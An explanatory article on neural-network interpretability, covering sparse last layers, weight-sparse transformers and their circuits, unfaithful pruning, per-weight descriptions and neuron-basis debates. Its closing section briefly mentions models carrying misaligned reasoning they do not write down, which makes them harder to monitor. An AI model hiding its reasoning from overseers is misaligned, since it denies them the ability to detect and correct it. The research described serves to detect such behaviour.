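A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which later neurons use as an input. For example, a neuron with weights of 2, −1 and 0 and inputs of 3, 4 and 5 has an activation of 6 − 4 + 0 = 2. Weights are parameters, so they stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the network's input.

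In an ordinary network nearly all the weights are non-zero, so each neuron depends on many others. A neuron can also respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts. If so, a person can't tell from one neuron's activation which concept is present.

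A network can be sparse in its weights or in its activations. If its weights are sparse, most connections are missing for every input. If its activations are sparse, all the connections may exist, but only a few units are active for any one input, and different inputs may activate different units. The online note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that sparse weights also guarantee few interactions between units, which a person needs in order to trace a calculation.

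A sparse autoencoder provides sparse activations for an existing network. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations at one point in the original, using a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one concept that a person can name. But a list of active concepts doesn't explain how the network gets from one layer's concepts to the next, and circuits built from these units can be very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites a method whose circuits have thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) also warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Researchers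 were still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

### A sparse last layer

An early compromise was to make only the last layer of the network sparse. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) divided an image network into two parts. The first part, by far the larger, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called deep features. The second part, the last layer, is a linear model that uses these features to calculate a total for each of 1,000 categories.

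Wong and colleagues left the first part unchanged and refitted the last layer with elastic net, the method behind the Hannum clock. They found that about 20 features per category were enough for good accuracy. The sparse version they chose for further tests classified 72.2 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 74.0 percent for the original.

Looking only at the largest coefficients of a dense layer can give a poor idea of what the layer does, although it is simpler than making the layer sparse. When Wong and colleagues let each layer use only its ten largest coefficients per category, the dense layer's accuracy fell to 58.5 percent and the sparse layer's to 69.8 percent. In a language model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, the dense layer's five largest coefficients gave 53.1 percent accuracy, little better than guessing, while the sparse layer's five largest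 gave 90.4 percent.

The researchers then tested whether people could guess what the image network would do. Online workers saw five of the features that a layer used for one category, as pictures generated by software, with their coefficients. They didn't learn the category's name. From three photographs, they had to choose the one to which the network gave the highest probability for that category. Over about 1,000 tasks for each version, the results were:

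| Last layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 63.0% |
| Dense | 35.6% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Hiding the category's name was a good precaution, because otherwise workers could have guessed by picking the best picture of the named object. The result also held whether or not the right photograph belonged to the category. Part of the gap arises because five features are a much larger share of about 20 than of 2,048. But this is also the practical advantage of a sparse layer, since a few pictures can represent most of it.

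The workers matched pictures by eye and did no arithmetic. To work out which category the network would choose, a person given all 2,048 features would still have to calculate 1,000 totals of about 20 terms each, or about 20,000 multiplications. To get the features, the person would have to run the rest of the network, which is as dense as before.

A sparse last layer can still help an auditor. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that flags toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it because an earlier version treated mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the new version counted such words as evidence against toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, some scores fell below 0.5, the threshold for flagging a comment. The published examples started at 0.51 or 0.52 and dropped by only 0.03 to 0.06,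 so they are better evidence that the word lowers the score than that the effect is large.

### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the whole network sparse. They trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on Python code. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. It begins with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, down to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. The L0 count doesn't show which way to adjust a weight, so the program adjusts the weights in the usual way and limits the count afterwards. The researchers also limited nonzero activations, but only to about 1 in 4.

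A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others, so each behaviour should depend on fewer parts. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The program removed neurons and channels (the numbers that layers pass to one another) by freezing them at their average activation, so that they no longer responded to the input. It removed as many as it could while keeping the error on the task at a set level, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent.

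The remaining neurons and channels are the circuit's nodes, and the non-zero weights between them are its edges. On average across the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When the researchers did the reverse and removed only the circuit's nodes, the model did much worse on the task, so it had been relying on those nodes.

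### How the model closes a quotation mark

In one task, a line of code opens a string of text with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
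2. Several layers later, an attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first neuron to locate the mark and the second to copy its type.
3. If the copied number is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

An attention head gives each earlier token a share of its attention according to two numbers, the current token's query and the earlier token's key:

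share for one token = e^(query × key) ÷ (sum of e^(query × key) over all tokens)

Suppose the line has six tokens, the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. The numbers are invented, but the real circuit follows the same pattern. The mark's share is 403 ÷ (403 + 5), or about 99 percent. The head then averages a third number, the value, weighted by these shares. If the value is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.99 or −0.99. A reader can work this out with a scientific calculator, and can tell without any arithmetic that changing the opening mark would change the prediction.

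The circuit's central parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network but use only 9 of them here. Some of these parts keep the same meaning across ordinary Python code, but others also respond to different things.

### The bracket counter and the error it predicted

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket, as in `[1, 2]`, or two, as in `[[1, 2]]`, where one list is inside another. The model detects the opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

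In an invented example with a cut-off of 0.15, a flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two. But the average also depends on the list's length. If the nested list has twenty tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to wrongly close it with one bracket.

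Gao and colleagues made this prediction from the circuit and then confirmed it on the unpruned model, which made the mistake on long lists. The circuit also suggested that stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average and produce an extra closing bracket, and they did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than a low error on the original task, because they concerned new inputs and the whole network behaved as predicted.

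The explanation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues published a diagram with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also belong to the circuit. They removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They are "reasonably confident" in their explanation of the bracket circuit and more confident in the one for quotation marks, but they only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

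### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar ability, largely because current hardware and training methods suit dense networks. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the gap, but they don't expect sparse networks of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out building the most capable models this way.

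The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained, which they had picked because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about four working years to explain a thousand equally simple behaviours. Circuits for harder tasks would be much larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

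Size is another obstacle. If the number of non-zero weights stays fixed, a wider network predicts better and has smaller circuits, because each neuron has fewer connections. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in their current models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

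### Circuits that misrepresent the network

Pruning can find a small set of nodes that does a task, but those nodes may not do it the way the whole network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse transformers on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller than a dense model's. On one of three tasks, however, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and those were only slightly smaller.

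Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The original model had no reason to learn this rule, but the program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is some reassurance, but a person who saw only the 30-node circuit might conclude that the model had learned the rule.

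Pruning also changed how parts of the network behaved. An attention head that had focused on the name in the original model spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence in the pruned circuit. A neuron-like node that had been positive for male names became negative for female ones.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. Drori's pruning examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model didn't use that shortcut, since it was right for 81 percent of sentences in which both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that did well on the pruning examples. Many of those 77 circuits used the shortcut and failed when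 both names had the same gender.

As Drori acknowledges, these results cast doubt on the pruning method, not on sparse training. They also apply less directly to the circuits from OpenAI. Drori set discarded nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful, but they would have needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name. The bracket counter also correctly predicted the full model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used for pruning, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

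A reader of Drori's post suggested a stricter check, in which an adversarial program searches for discarded nodes that make the circuit fail when switched back on. A circuit that passes can't depend on a lucky combination of missing nodes.

Other ways of finding circuits can mislead too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate a network's layers. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Its outputs matched the network's, but a person studying it would have learned the wrong account of how the network produced them.

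### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by testing when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short computer rules that might describe them, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

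To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight only where the rule applies − normal error) ÷ (error without the weight − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.3400 and rises to 2.3440 without the weight. If restoring the weight at "import" and "from" brings the error down to 2.3404, the recovery is 1 − 0.0004 ÷ 0.0040, or 90 percent. The researchers also restore the weight everywhere except at those words, which should recover almost none of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 percent of the effect and this reverse test recovers no more than 25 percent. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would always recover the full effect.

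A rule can fit one body of text by luck, so the strictest test repeats the check on ten new samples and requires a reliably high average. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
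| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Under the strictest test, the sparse model's pass rate is more than six times the dense model's. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed, which is better than average.

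Still, 85 percent of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The true share of understandable weights may be higher than 15 percent, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Rates on the less strict tests also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

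A rule that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not its effect in those cases. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and the rules link several of them to numbers of different lengths. These rules help explain what the neuron responds to, but calculating its activation still requires the weights and inputs.

### Applying the methods to dense networks

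People mostly use dense models, so researchers would like to apply what they learn from sparse models to dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with the colon that follows "while True" in Python had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

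Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly from the dense model. They replace a table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then switch units off to find a circuit, as before. Yan and colleagues reached the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1 percent of the data, and their circuits generally had fewer connections. They replaced one table at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and all 48 main tables in the much smaller GPT-2. Fewer connections should make a circuit easier to read, but the comparison counts connections, not how well people understand the circuit.

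If a dense model's own neurons were readable, none of these extra methods would be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoder units do. Cammarata went further in an October 2026 essay, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that in one 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activations matter.

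Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some support by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

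Even if each neuron were readable, a person would still have a great many to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that one model could keep only its most active neurons, about 8 percent of those in the parts tested, with a 2.9 percent rise in error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and tested 23 models of different sizes. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters to a person following the computation because they have to work through each neuron, just as they would have to work through each feature in a linear model that uses a small share of a million candidates.

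testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, that descriptions of neurons may hold for familiar text but fail on unusual inputs such as nonsense or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Those are the inputs on which an auditor most needs to anticipate the model. A description should also predict behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would, which is the guessing trap again.

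### Whether any of these networks is simulatable

None of the complete networks here is simulatable, because nobody could run one by hand in a reasonable time. The smallest of Drori's sparse models has about half a million non-zero weights. If a prediction used each weight once, a person who took ten seconds per multiplication would need about 58 days of continuous work to predict one token.

The quote-closing circuit comes much closer to being simulatable. With everything else frozen, it is a small model that a programmer could run, and they could say how its answer would change with the opening mark. But the programmer would be simulating the circuit instead of the network. A hospital can avoid this problem by using the shortened formula to calculate its scores, but nobody would replace a model that writes code with a circuit that only chooses between two quotation marks. The circuit is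 useful as an explanation of the larger model, and that requires evidence that the larger model works the same way.

Descriptions of single weights and neurons are closer to what Lipton calls decomposability, in which each part has an intuitive meaning. Describing every part would still not make a network simulatable, because a person would have to combine thousands of parts to get an output. The descriptions could still help an auditor, as the graphs in the pneumonia model did, if they are reliable for the parts that matter.

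Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edges is only a proxy for whether people understand a circuit. A simulation test would measure understanding more directly. Programmers who had not worked on the bracket counter could study its diagram, then predict the full model's answers on new lists, chosen so that the model gets half of them wrong. A comparison group would make the same predictions after seeing only examples of the model's answers. Comparing the two groups would show whether the explanation helps anyone besides the people who spent a day working it out.

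### The shift away from complete explanations

For some of the largest research teams, fully explaining a network is no longer the main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and was using experiments to measure its progress.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of a model's unwanted behaviour and detecting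 misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down. The change is partly due to urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text.

Sparse circuits could still contribute to this work. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse counterpart to a large model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception or the refusal of requests, which would take far less computing than covering everything the model does. They also hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look in them for patterns that also appear in larger dense models. Both plans depend on whether complex behaviour can be described reasonably simply, and Gao and colleagues accept that this may not be possible for more capable models.
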